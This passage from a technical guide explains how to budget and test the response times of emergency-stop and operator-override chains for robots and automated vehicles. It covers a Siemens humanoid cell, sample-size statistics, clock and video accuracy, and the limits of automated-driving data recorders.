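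Giving the steering software higher priority helped most of the time, but 2 of its 4,857 responses still missed their 125-millisecond limit. The overloaded tracker had also flooded the messaging software that both programs used. When a manager reserved processor time for steering and moved the tracker to a lower class when it fell behind, none of 4,826 responses missed the limit. The manager used 30 to 40 percent of one processor core.

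A distracted operator has the same effect on the human stages. Suppose a supervisor is on the phone in 10 percent of runs. In those runs, the supervisor takes 2 seconds instead of 1 to understand the alarm, and 1 second instead of 0.4 to press the button because they have to put the phone down. Separate tests would show each stage to be slow in 10 percent of runs. An engineer who assumed the stages were independent would expect both to be slow in 1 percent of runs, but both are slow in 10 percent.

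A condition that affects two stages can also keep them from reaching their peak loads at the same time. Blass and colleagues describe a robot whose object tracker has its heaviest load in a busy city, while the software that finds the robot's position from landmarks has its heaviest load in empty countryside. The robot is never in both places at once, so a processor sized for the sum of the two peaks would be larger than necessary.

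The best evidence for the budget is the total time measured in complete runs, with each run's stage times kept together. Where the team knows what causes the times to vary, it can also set a separate budget for each condition. Yano and Azumi recommend this kind of separation for driving software, calculating the effect of a crowded scene directly and using probabilities only for the remaining variation.

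### The Siemens humanoid cell

Ding and colleagues built a complete timing budget for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes along a conveyor at a Siemens laboratory. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless safety protocol, and software on the robot commands the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

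| Step | Lowest value (ms) | Highest value (ms) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | 11 | Specified |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 | 10 | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 | 40 | Measured |
| Radio carries the command | 30 | 39 | Measured |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5 | 20 | Measured |
| Robot reaches a standstill | 300 | 1,000 | Measured |
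| Total | 365 | 1,120 | |

The higher total matches Ding and colleagues' worst case of 1.1 seconds. The robot's own stop accounts for 89 percent of that total.

However, they state that a certifiable worst case has to use the radio link's watchdog limit of 192 milliseconds, in case the link fails. Replacing 39 milliseconds with 192 raises the total to 1,273 milliseconds. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s in ISO 13855, the extra 153 milliseconds adds about 0.24 metres of separation. Before any allowance for reaching, the approach distance becomes 2.04 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace.

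The controller's 40 milliseconds may also be too low. That is the length of one program cycle, and a signal that arrives just after the controller has read its inputs could wait almost a full cycle before the next cycle processes it. Unless the 40 milliseconds already includes that wait, the worst case is closer to 80 milliseconds.

**What the labels mean.** The three labels describe where a value comes from, and they support different claims.

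| Label | Source | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Data sheet | The maker promises this time under stated conditions |
| Configured | A setting in the system | The system applies a chosen delay, or reacts if a message exceeds the limit |
| Measured | A test | The step took this long in the runs that someone recorded |

Of the 1,273-millisecond total, 11 milliseconds are specified, 202 are configured and 1,060 are measured. About 83 percent of the budget therefore comes from measurements, which don't guarantee that the next run will be as quick. A timer could cut the power to a conventional machine if a stop took too long, but a humanoid would fall if it lost power, so the longest part of this budget is also the hardest to enforce.

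Ding and colleagues tested four ways of interrupting the communication link, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired connection, and stopping the safety controller. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

They write that these times match the watchdog limit plus the stopping time. The lower end matches, since 192 + 300 = 492 milliseconds. At the upper end, 192 + 1,000 = 1,192 milliseconds, about 0.1 seconds less than the slowest trial. The robot may have taken longer than one second to stop, or the timing may have included a delay that the formula leaves out. If the robot took longer to stop, the full budget rises to about 1.38 seconds and the separation increases by another 0.17 metres.

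Twelve successes also don't rule out rare failures. A robot that fell in 22 percent of such stops would still have a 5 percent chance of completing 12 trials without a fall. The researchers planned 20 to 30 trials for each kind of disturbance, including people crossing the curtain while the robot walks or lifts, but left those results for a later study.

One of their formulas overestimates how far the robot could advance, which is a cautious error. It multiplies the robot's speed by the whole response time and then adds the braking distance, although the response time already includes braking. At 0.5 m/s, with an even slowdown over one second, the formula gives 0.81 metres for the 1.12-second budget, but the robot would travel 0.31 metres.

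### Adding an operator to the cell

The cell also has an emergency stop button. The next table gives invented times for an operator who watches the robot from a desk, followed by the Siemens values for the rest of the chain. The slow operator represents a high percentile, since takeover times have a long tail.

| Stage | Typical operator (s) | Slow operator (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and alert | 0.30 | 0.30 |
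| Understanding | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Pressing the button | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Input, controller, radio and reception | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Robot reaches a standstill | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.16 | 6.36 |

Understanding is the longest stage in both columns and takes up 63 percent of the slow operator's total. Cutting the watchdog limit from 192 to 100 milliseconds would shorten that total by about 1 percent, so work on the radio would do little to shorten the human path. On the automatic path, the robot's stop is the longest stage by far. Neither path includes confirmation, which adds at least a second for a robot that has to balance.

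A person who crosses the curtain 2.2 metres from the robot at 1.6 m/s reaches the robot in 1.38 seconds. The automatic path takes 1.27 seconds to stop the robot, which leaves about a tenth of a second before subtracting any allowance for reaching or confirmation. With the button, the machine stages alone take 1.26 seconds, so the operator would have 0.12 seconds to notice the person, understand the danger and press the button.

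A human path can't be the primary protection if the operator's slow responses take longer than the time the machine stages leave. The operator also has to be at the desk. One who is away for six minutes in every hour will miss about 10 percent of randomly timed hazards, however fast they are the rest of the time. In the Siemens cell, the light curtain and the layout provide the primary protection, and the emergency stop is supplementary, as the standard for emergency stops requires.

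The button is still worth having because an operator can notice things that the curtain can't, such as a robot starting to topple. But it adds less protection than a fully separate path would, because it relies on the same controller, radio link and walking software as the curtain. Suppose the curtain misses 1 intrusion in 1,000, the operator is too late 1 time in 5, and the shared equipment fails 1 time in 500. If these failures are independent, adding the operator reduces the overall failure rate only from about 1 in 334 to 1 in 455. An independent route to the robot would help more than a faster operator.

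### Where to put the margin

Engineers can start with the times that they can't change. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) does this for a car that sends partly processed camera data to a remote computer, with a limit of 100 milliseconds for quick reactions. For a mid-sized model, sensing takes 5 milliseconds, preparing the data up to 8, running the model 58 and issuing the command 3. These fixed steps use 74 milliseconds, so the network and the queue for a processor have to share the remaining 26. Network scheduling alone can take more than 50 when many cars share a cell. A larger model needs 145 milliseconds to run, which rules it out before the team has considered the network at all. (The 3 milliseconds end when the car issues the command, so braking is extra.)

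Blass and colleagues divided a one-second limit in a similar way. Their robot makes an emergency stop if its position estimate is more than a second old. Its laser scanner produces a scan every 200 milliseconds, but a scan is occasionally incomplete, so a usable one can take 400. That left 600 milliseconds for processing, which they split into 150 for handling the scan and 450 for calculating the position.

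Tokariev and Deantoni (2026) note in *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* that many other divisions would meet the 30-millisecond limit in their example, an emergency braking system. Each stage's time limit also has to be compatible with its cycle. As printed, the example allows the controller to run for up to 15 milliseconds but requires it to finish before its next run, about 10 milliseconds later, so it can't use the full 15. This does no harm unless someone lengthens the cycle to use the full allowance, which could push the total above 30 milliseconds.

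One shared reserve at the end of the chain is usually more useful than a separate reserve in each stage. Suppose five independent stages each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Adding two standard deviations to every stage lengthens the budget by 1 second, while adding two standard deviations of the total lengthens it by only 0.45 seconds, because some stages will usually be quick when others are slow. If one cause can slow all five stages together, the team needs the full second.

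When stages share a reserve, a test should count lateness across the whole chain, because one program can use time that another has saved. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) counts late results this way. It also includes runs that exceed the limit when calculating its 99th percentile. If a test left out overrides that timed out, a system would look faster the more often it failed.

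The size of the reserve depends on what happens when a response is slightly late. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several driving models with added delay. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the models completed at least 91 percent of routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8 percent and collided on at least 83 percent. If performance drops this sharply beyond a certain delay, a system that usually runs only 20 milliseconds below that limit has little protection against the extra delay from a busy processor.

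### Worst cases or probabilities

A worst-case budget adds up the longest time for each stage. It requires no information about how often long times occur or whether they occur together, and an inspector can check it by simple addition. It suits stages with an enforced limit, such as a radio link with a watchdog.

Adding up worst-case times may give a total far longer than anything that can happen. Blass and colleagues found a program whose longest run took 56 milliseconds. Forty consecutive runs at that length would take 2,240 milliseconds, but no forty consecutive runs in their recordings took more than 122 milliseconds. A budget based on the larger figure could make a usable robot look too slow.

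For some stages, nobody knows the worst-case time. Yano and Azumi argue that on the powerful processors used in automated cars, a fixed worst-case figure is too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin can still be too short. The worst-case response time of a human operator is even harder to determine, because the operator may have fallen asleep.

A probabilistic budget instead gives the chance of exceeding a limit, which a team can compare with the failure rate it will accept. *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* (Günzel, Ueter and colleagues, 2023) provides such guarantees for chains of programs, accounting for both varying response times and outright failures. A probabilistic budget makes better use of the available time but requires much more evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 exceeds a limit, a team needs about 3,000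 independent runs with none late. A team can test a radio link that many times in an afternoon, but a human supervisor would come to expect the alarms, so the later runs would no longer measure the response to a surprise.

The calculation also depends on its assumptions about whether delays coincide. Tokariev and Deantoni set hard limits first and then add probabilities within them, so new measurements can change the expected times without loosening the limits. But their simulation draws each timing value independently of the one before, whereas an overloaded processor tends to produce several slow runs in a row.

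An override budget can combine the two approaches by using worst-case limits for the machine stages and a high percentile for the operator, with a timer to cover the runs in which the operator is slower than that. If a robot raises an alert with 5 seconds left and needs 1.3 seconds to stop by itself, it can wait at most 3.7 seconds for the operator, minus the time for confirmation and any reserve. Yano and Azumi add that the fallback must have guaranteed computing resources because it has to work when other programs are failing. The timer doesn't help with a hazard that only the operator has noticed, because no alert starts it.

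## Running a test that times every stage

A complete test run needs a realistic hazard, an operator who isn't expecting it, and instruments that agree on the time.

### Rules, scenarios and triggers

Before the first run, the team writes down its rules for hazard onset, the deadline and the safe state. It also decides which operator input counts as correct, how long to wait for it, and when it may discard a run. A full memory card in the camera is a fair reason to discard a run because it has nothing to do with how the run went, but the team should not discard one because the supervisor "wasn't really trying".

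The test scenarios should interrupt the machine at different points in its work. Ding and colleagues list eight for their humanoid cell. In three, someone crosses the light curtain while the robot is walking, picking up a cube or putting one down. In two, someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling a cube. In another, the link fails during movement. The last two cover repeated resets and needless stops. A warehouse team could add a scenario in which a second alarm arrives while the supervisor is dealing with the first.

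Three speeds, three loads, three floor conditions and three supervisor activities make 81 combinations. Engineers can first run the machine without an operator to find the slowest ones, then use their limited operator time on those.

In the warehouse, a motor could push a dummy along a rail and out from between the racks. A switch on the rail would record hazard onset without relying on the robot's sensors. The release has to come at random moments. If a script always releases the dummy on the full second, and a detector that runs every 100 milliseconds also starts on the full second, every trial will include the same wait for the detector's next run. The test could then miss almost 100 milliseconds of delay.

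Some scenarios need a fault as well as a hazard. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, approval authorities simulate a fault inside a unit by feeding in the signals the fault would produce. They also check situations such as a connection problem or an absent remote operator. A robot team could freeze a camera image or delay every radio message by 50 milliseconds. A slow link is worth testing separately from a broken one, because its messages may arrive soon enough to keep the watchdog from stopping the robot.

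An override test doesn't necessarily measure time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. In one test, someone outside the moving car performs the override action, and the car later leaves its minimal risk condition. The steps contain no time limit, although the approval authority sets the pass criteria and could add one. A manufacturer could follow the same steps and record all eight timestamps.

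### Instruments

| Timestamp | Suitable instrument |
|---|---|
| t0, hazard onset | Switch on the dummy's rail |
| t1, detection | Detector's log |
| t2, alert | Microphone or light sensor at the supervisor's desk |
| t3, operator awareness | Questions in separate, paused runs, with gaze tracking as supporting evidence |
| t4, operator input | Electrical signal from the button |
| t5, controller acceptance | Log of commands entering the motor drives, plus a network log for the command's arrival |
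| t6 and t7, stopped and confirmed safe | External position sensor and high-speed video |

A microphone records when the loudspeaker sounds an alert, which can be later than the time the software logs. A gaze tracker can show that the supervisor never looked at the right screen.

The external motion sensor needs enough precision to distinguish a stop from a slow creep. Suppose it measures position to the nearest millimetre, 100 times a second. A change of one millimetre between two readings looks like a speed of 100 mm/s, even if the robot is barely moving. Measuring the same change over 0.1 seconds reduces the apparent speed to 10 mm/s. Engineers who analyse the recording afterwards can centre this window on the moment of interest, so it need not make the recorded stop time later.

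### Clock and video accuracy

If two devices log the two ends of a stage, any difference between their clocks shifts the measured time by the same amount. Suppose a command takes 20 milliseconds to reach the robot. If the robot's clock is 15 milliseconds ahead of the desk's, the command appears to take 35. If it is 25 milliseconds behind, the command appears to arrive 5 milliseconds before the supervisor sends it. If one clock times both hazard onset and the safe state, the total is unaffected, so a correct total doesn't show that the stage times are correct.

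Computers usually synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages and assuming that each direction takes half the round trip. On a link like the one Motional reported for its robotaxis, with a delay of 300 milliseconds in one direction and 80 in the other, that assumption would set the clocks 110 milliseconds apart. Synchronising over a wired connection during setup avoids the problem. Clocks also drift. An error of 20 parts per million, plausible for an ordinary computer clock, adds up to 72 milliseconds in an hour.

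A simple check is to send one electrical pulse to every logger and to a lamp in view of every camera, at the start and end of each run. Ding and colleagues put their controller traces, robot logs, network logs and high-frame-rate video on a shared time base to match each electrical event to the visible stop.

A camera recording at 30 frames per second captures a frame every 33 milliseconds. If a stage takes 20 milliseconds, it starts and ends between the same two frames in 40 percent of runs, and the video shows a duration of zero. In the other 60 percent, a frame falls between the start and the end, and the video shows 33 milliseconds. The average over many runs is 20 milliseconds, but no single reading is right. The longest reading would still be 33 milliseconds if the stage sometimes took 30, so this camera can't establish a worst case.

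At 240 frames per second, a 20-millisecond stage would be measured as 17 or 21 milliseconds. The error can be almost one frame interval in either direction. To time that stage to within 10 percent, the team needs 500 frames per second. For a half-second braking stage, 30 frames per second gives an error of less than 7 percent, which may be good enough.

Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance* specifies cameras that record 20 to 30 frames per second and a laser scanner that rotates 10 times a second. That equipment can follow traffic over several seconds but can't resolve a 20-millisecond stage. Wang and Zhou found a median gap of 80 milliseconds between a driver's first input and disengagement. Their video runs at 20 frames per second, so it would show that gap as 50 or 100 milliseconds. The car's signals, recorded up to 100 times a second, can show it in steps of 10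 milliseconds.

### Surprise, practice and ethics

An operator who knows that an alarm is coming will watch the screen and keep a hand near the button. Repeated trials shorten the response further. Suppose a supervisor takes 3.0 seconds in the first trial, then 2.2, 1.8 and 1.6, and then 1.5 in each of six more. The first response is the best guide to a real alarm, but the average is 1.76 seconds, about 40 percent lower.

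The cleanest design gives each operator one unexpected hazard, at a random point in a session of ordinary work. The session should include the usual number of false alarms, because they affect how seriously people take a real one. Operators should already know how the button works, but they shouldn't have practised the test scenario. If the site holds a drill every month, a test four weeks after the last one will give a fair measure of how much operators retain from it.

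Testing 59 people in two-hour sessions takes 118 hours and produces only 59 first responses. The team can use later trials to time the machine stages or to measure how much practice helps, as long as it reports them separately from the first responses.

Ethics limits how realistic the test can be. Nobody should stand in front of a robot whose stopping time is in doubt, but a supervisor who recognises a dummy knows that no one will get hurt. One compromise is to show the supervisor a video of a person stepping into the aisle while the real robot approaches an empty spot. The button still sends the robot a real stop command. Participants must agree beforehand to unannounced events, and the team must explain the deception afterwards. The video should also end before any apparent injury, so the test can't measure later responses.

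A tester also needs a separate way to stop the robot if the trial goes wrong. A harness can prevent damage when a humanoid falls, but a tight one can hold up a robot that would have fallen without it. Leaving slack in the line and measuring its tension shows whether the robot balanced by itself.

### Simulator, test track and field

| | Simulator | Test track or closed work cell | Field recordings |
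|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard onset | Known exactly | Set by the test equipment | Inferred from the recording |
| Operator | Knows the danger isn't real | Usually expects something to happen | Has real work and real risk |
| Brakes and network | Modelled | Real | Real, under changing conditions |
| Dangerous cases | Easy to repeat | Possible with dummies | Rare, and nobody can repeat them |
| Best use | First responses from many operators | Machine stages and complete runs | Checking whether the tests resemble real use |

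Wang and Zhou describe the trade-offs between methods for studying drivers. A simulator lets researchers vary the warning and the traffic, but its risks and system behaviour differ from those on the road. Track and road experiments with takeover requests tend to be small and scripted. Recordings of ordinary driving capture real decisions, but many of the takeovers in them follow no request, so researchers can't measure a delay from alert to action for those takeovers.

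A team therefore gets the best evidence by measuring first responses in a simulator, repeating some of the measurements on a track to check for a difference, and comparing both with logs from normal operation. The EU rules similarly require manufacturers to show that simulated results correlate with physical tests, and simulation can't replace the physical tests that the rules prescribe.

S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the new UN framework also calls for credible methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world trials, but the framework doesn't include a ready-made timing test. A co-chair of the drafting group says in a meeting record, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on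 strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A manufacturer that claims its override is quick enough will have to choose a test and justify it.

### How many runs

Each independent run has a 95 percent chance of falling at or below the true 95th percentile. The chance that all n runs do so is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that the slowest run exceeds the true 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>

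| Runs | Chance that the slowest exceeds the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials per scenario, or at least 10 if resources are short. The slowest time in 10 trials is more likely than not to be below the true 95th percentile, so a team shouldn't present it as a worst case. With 59 trials, the team can use the slowest time as an upper limit for the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence. Doing the same for the 99th percentile takes 299 trials.

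With this method, a single unusually slow run sets the limit. To partly guard against that, a team can plan 93 runs and use the second-slowest time, which gives the same confidence for the 95th percentile. It has to choose this rule before seeing the results.

These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If a team divides 59 runs among six scenarios, it has about ten for each. The runs also have to be independent, and ten runs with the same supervisor are not. Suppose six supervisors do ten runs each, and half of the variation in response times comes from differences between people. For estimating the average, those 60 runs are worth only about 11 independent ones. The relevant formula is

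effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per person − 1) × share of variation between people)

The effective sample size here is 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10.9. Wang and Zhou group takeovers by driver when they calculate the uncertainty of their results, which accounts for the correlation between takeovers by the same driver.

### Runs without a response or a safe state

Suppose 60 supervisors take a simulator test that waits up to 10 seconds for a response. Of these, 54 respond within 4 seconds and 6 never respond. If the team drops those 6, it can report that everyone responded within 4 seconds, even though 10 percent of the supervisors hadn't responded after 10 seconds. With all 60 included, the observed 95th percentile response time is longer than 10 seconds.

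A run with no response belongs in the results as "longer than 10 seconds" and as a missed deadline. The team can still calculate the median, because for that they only need to know that the missing times were among the longest. They can't calculate an ordinary average, because entering 10 seconds for each missing response would make it too low. The same treatment applies if the robot never reaches a confirmed safe state. The times for the earlier stages of such a run are still valid, so the results should state how many runs each stage time is based on.

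Some runs end early for unrelated reasons, such as a failed recording. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study, uses the part of each run that the team observed. Suppose 10 runs begin, 5 reach a safe state within 2 seconds, and then one recording fails. Of the remaining 4, 2 reach a safe state by 3 seconds. The method assumes that the lost run would have gone like those 4, so it counts half of the 5 unfinished runs as safe by 3 seconds, for an estimate of 75 percent. Dropping the lost run would give 78 percent, and counting it as a failure would give 70 percent.

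Wang and Zhou use this method to estimate how long conflicts lasted after a takeover. They warn that it assumes the lost cases resemble the others, which may not hold because losing track of the vehicle ahead may itself depend on the traffic. In a robot test, the assumption fails for a run that a tester stopped because the robot was about to hit something, so that run counts as a failure.

An automatic fallback can also take over before a slow user finishes responding. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026 would require an automated car to abandon a handover and reach a minimal risk condition if the user isn't suitably engaged when the transition time expires. A test of such a car should record the handover as late and time the fallback separately, because counting the run simply as a success would credit the user with a stop the car made.

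A stage time can be negative, because an operator may see the hazard and press the button before the alarm sounds, which puts t4 before t2. Software that deletes negative times as errors would discard data from some of the most attentive operators. The clock check shows whether the events really happened in that order.

### What automated-driving recorders leave out

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires cars approved under it to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The system must log events such as activation, deactivation, takeover requests, collisions and minimum risk manoeuvres, and the reasons for some of them. UNECE has since added events such as lane changes, but the timestamps still have a resolution of one second and an accuracy of plus or minus one second.

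If each timestamp can be off by up to 1 second in either direction, two entries 3 seconds apart could describe events between 1 and 5 seconds apart. When two events share a timestamp, the record must show which came first, but it need not show how much time passed between them.

| Timestamp | What the required event log shows |
|---|---|
| t0, hazard onset | Nothing |
| t1, detection | Nothing directly, though an emergency manoeuvre shows that detection had happened |
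| t2, alert | The takeover request and its cause |
| t3, operator awareness | Nothing |
| t4, operator input | Only its effects, such as a deactivation or a suppressed input |
| t5, controller acceptance | Deactivation, which may come before the last automatic command |
| t6, change in motion achieved | Nothing directly |
| t7, confirmed safe state | Nothing |

The log is still useful for finding out who or what was driving. Entries for suppressed inputs are especially useful because they show that the driver tried to intervene and the car reduced or ignored the input. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) says the next generation of recorders is meant for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents.

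These newer recorders will capture more. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for timestamped events and a continuous record of vehicle motion and sensor information around triggers such as collisions. A proposed correction to the draft of UN Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. Investigators could use the images to estimate hazard onset and when the car stopped.

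But if a car asks its driver to take over and a collision follows 10 seconds later, the request falls outside that window. A successful override may also leave no continuous record, because no collision triggers one. A collection of such recordings would then contain mostly failures, so it couldn't show how long successful overrides take.

Ordinary crash recorders don't supply the missing timing data. UN Regulation 160, available on EUR-Lex, excludes the date and time of the event, as well as information about the driver. In a car with both recorders, the DSSAD logs when the crash recorder triggers, so investigators can match the two records, but only to within about a second. A manufacturer that wants to time every stage in service has to log far more than the rules require.

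### Reporting the results

Suppose the warehouse team slows its robot to 1 m/s, which raises the time available in the aisle to 4.4 seconds. The team then tests 59 supervisors, giving each one unexpected hazard. The results below are invented and assume instruments that agree to within 10 milliseconds.

| Stage | Runs timed | Median (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 59 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
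| Alerting | 59 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Understanding and operator action | 57 | 1.75 | No response in 2 runs |
| Transmission and acceptance | 57 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Actuator response | 57 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation | 57 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Total | 57 | 2.97 | Not reached in 2 runs |
| Confirmed safe by the deadline | | 54 of 59 runs | |

The medians for the operator and the total include the two runs without a response, which rank as the slowest. The stage medians add up to 2.93 seconds, while the median total is 2.97, because the sum of medians generally differs from the median of the sums. The table combines understanding and action because nothing in these runs could time t3. The team would report its estimate from the paused runs separately, with its source.

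The median total leaves 1.4 seconds to spare, but the override failed in 5 of 59 runs (8.5 percent). With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 17 percent. Faster brakes wouldn't help when a supervisor never responds, as happened with two of them, so this aisle still needs an automatic stop.

The table should come with the onset and safe-state rules, the deadline, the robot's speed and load, the floor condition, the network settings and every software version. Each value also needs its provenance label. Publishing every run is better still, because a single average would hide a wide range. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton, who found that non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and argued for reporting the full distribution.

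### When to repeat the test

A result applies to the machine and workplace that the team tested. Under Regulation 157, the approval authority can record a change as a simple revision if it is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects. A change that requires further inspections or tests becomes an extension of the approval. EU rules also require manufacturers to report changes to sensors or their installation for further assessment. A robot team can use a more specific list:

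| Change | What to time again |
|---|---|
| Update to detection software, or a moved sensor | Detection and alerting |
| Update to planning or control software | Acceptance, actuator response and confirmation |
| New payload or gripper | Actuator response and confirmation, after recalculating the deadline |
| New network, access point or radio settings | Alerting and transmission, including a lost link |
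| New alarm display, or more robots per supervisor | Understanding and operator action, with people who haven't done the test before |

After any of these changes, the team should also do some complete runs, because an update to one program can slow another that shares its processor. A few runs are enough to detect a broken stop, but not a slightly slower one. Suppose a stage's duration has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds and an update adds 0.05 seconds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 50 runs before the update and 50 after. A script can test a radio link that many times overnight, but testing operators means finding 50 new people, so it is worth keeping the alarm display unchanged unless there is a good reason to alter it.
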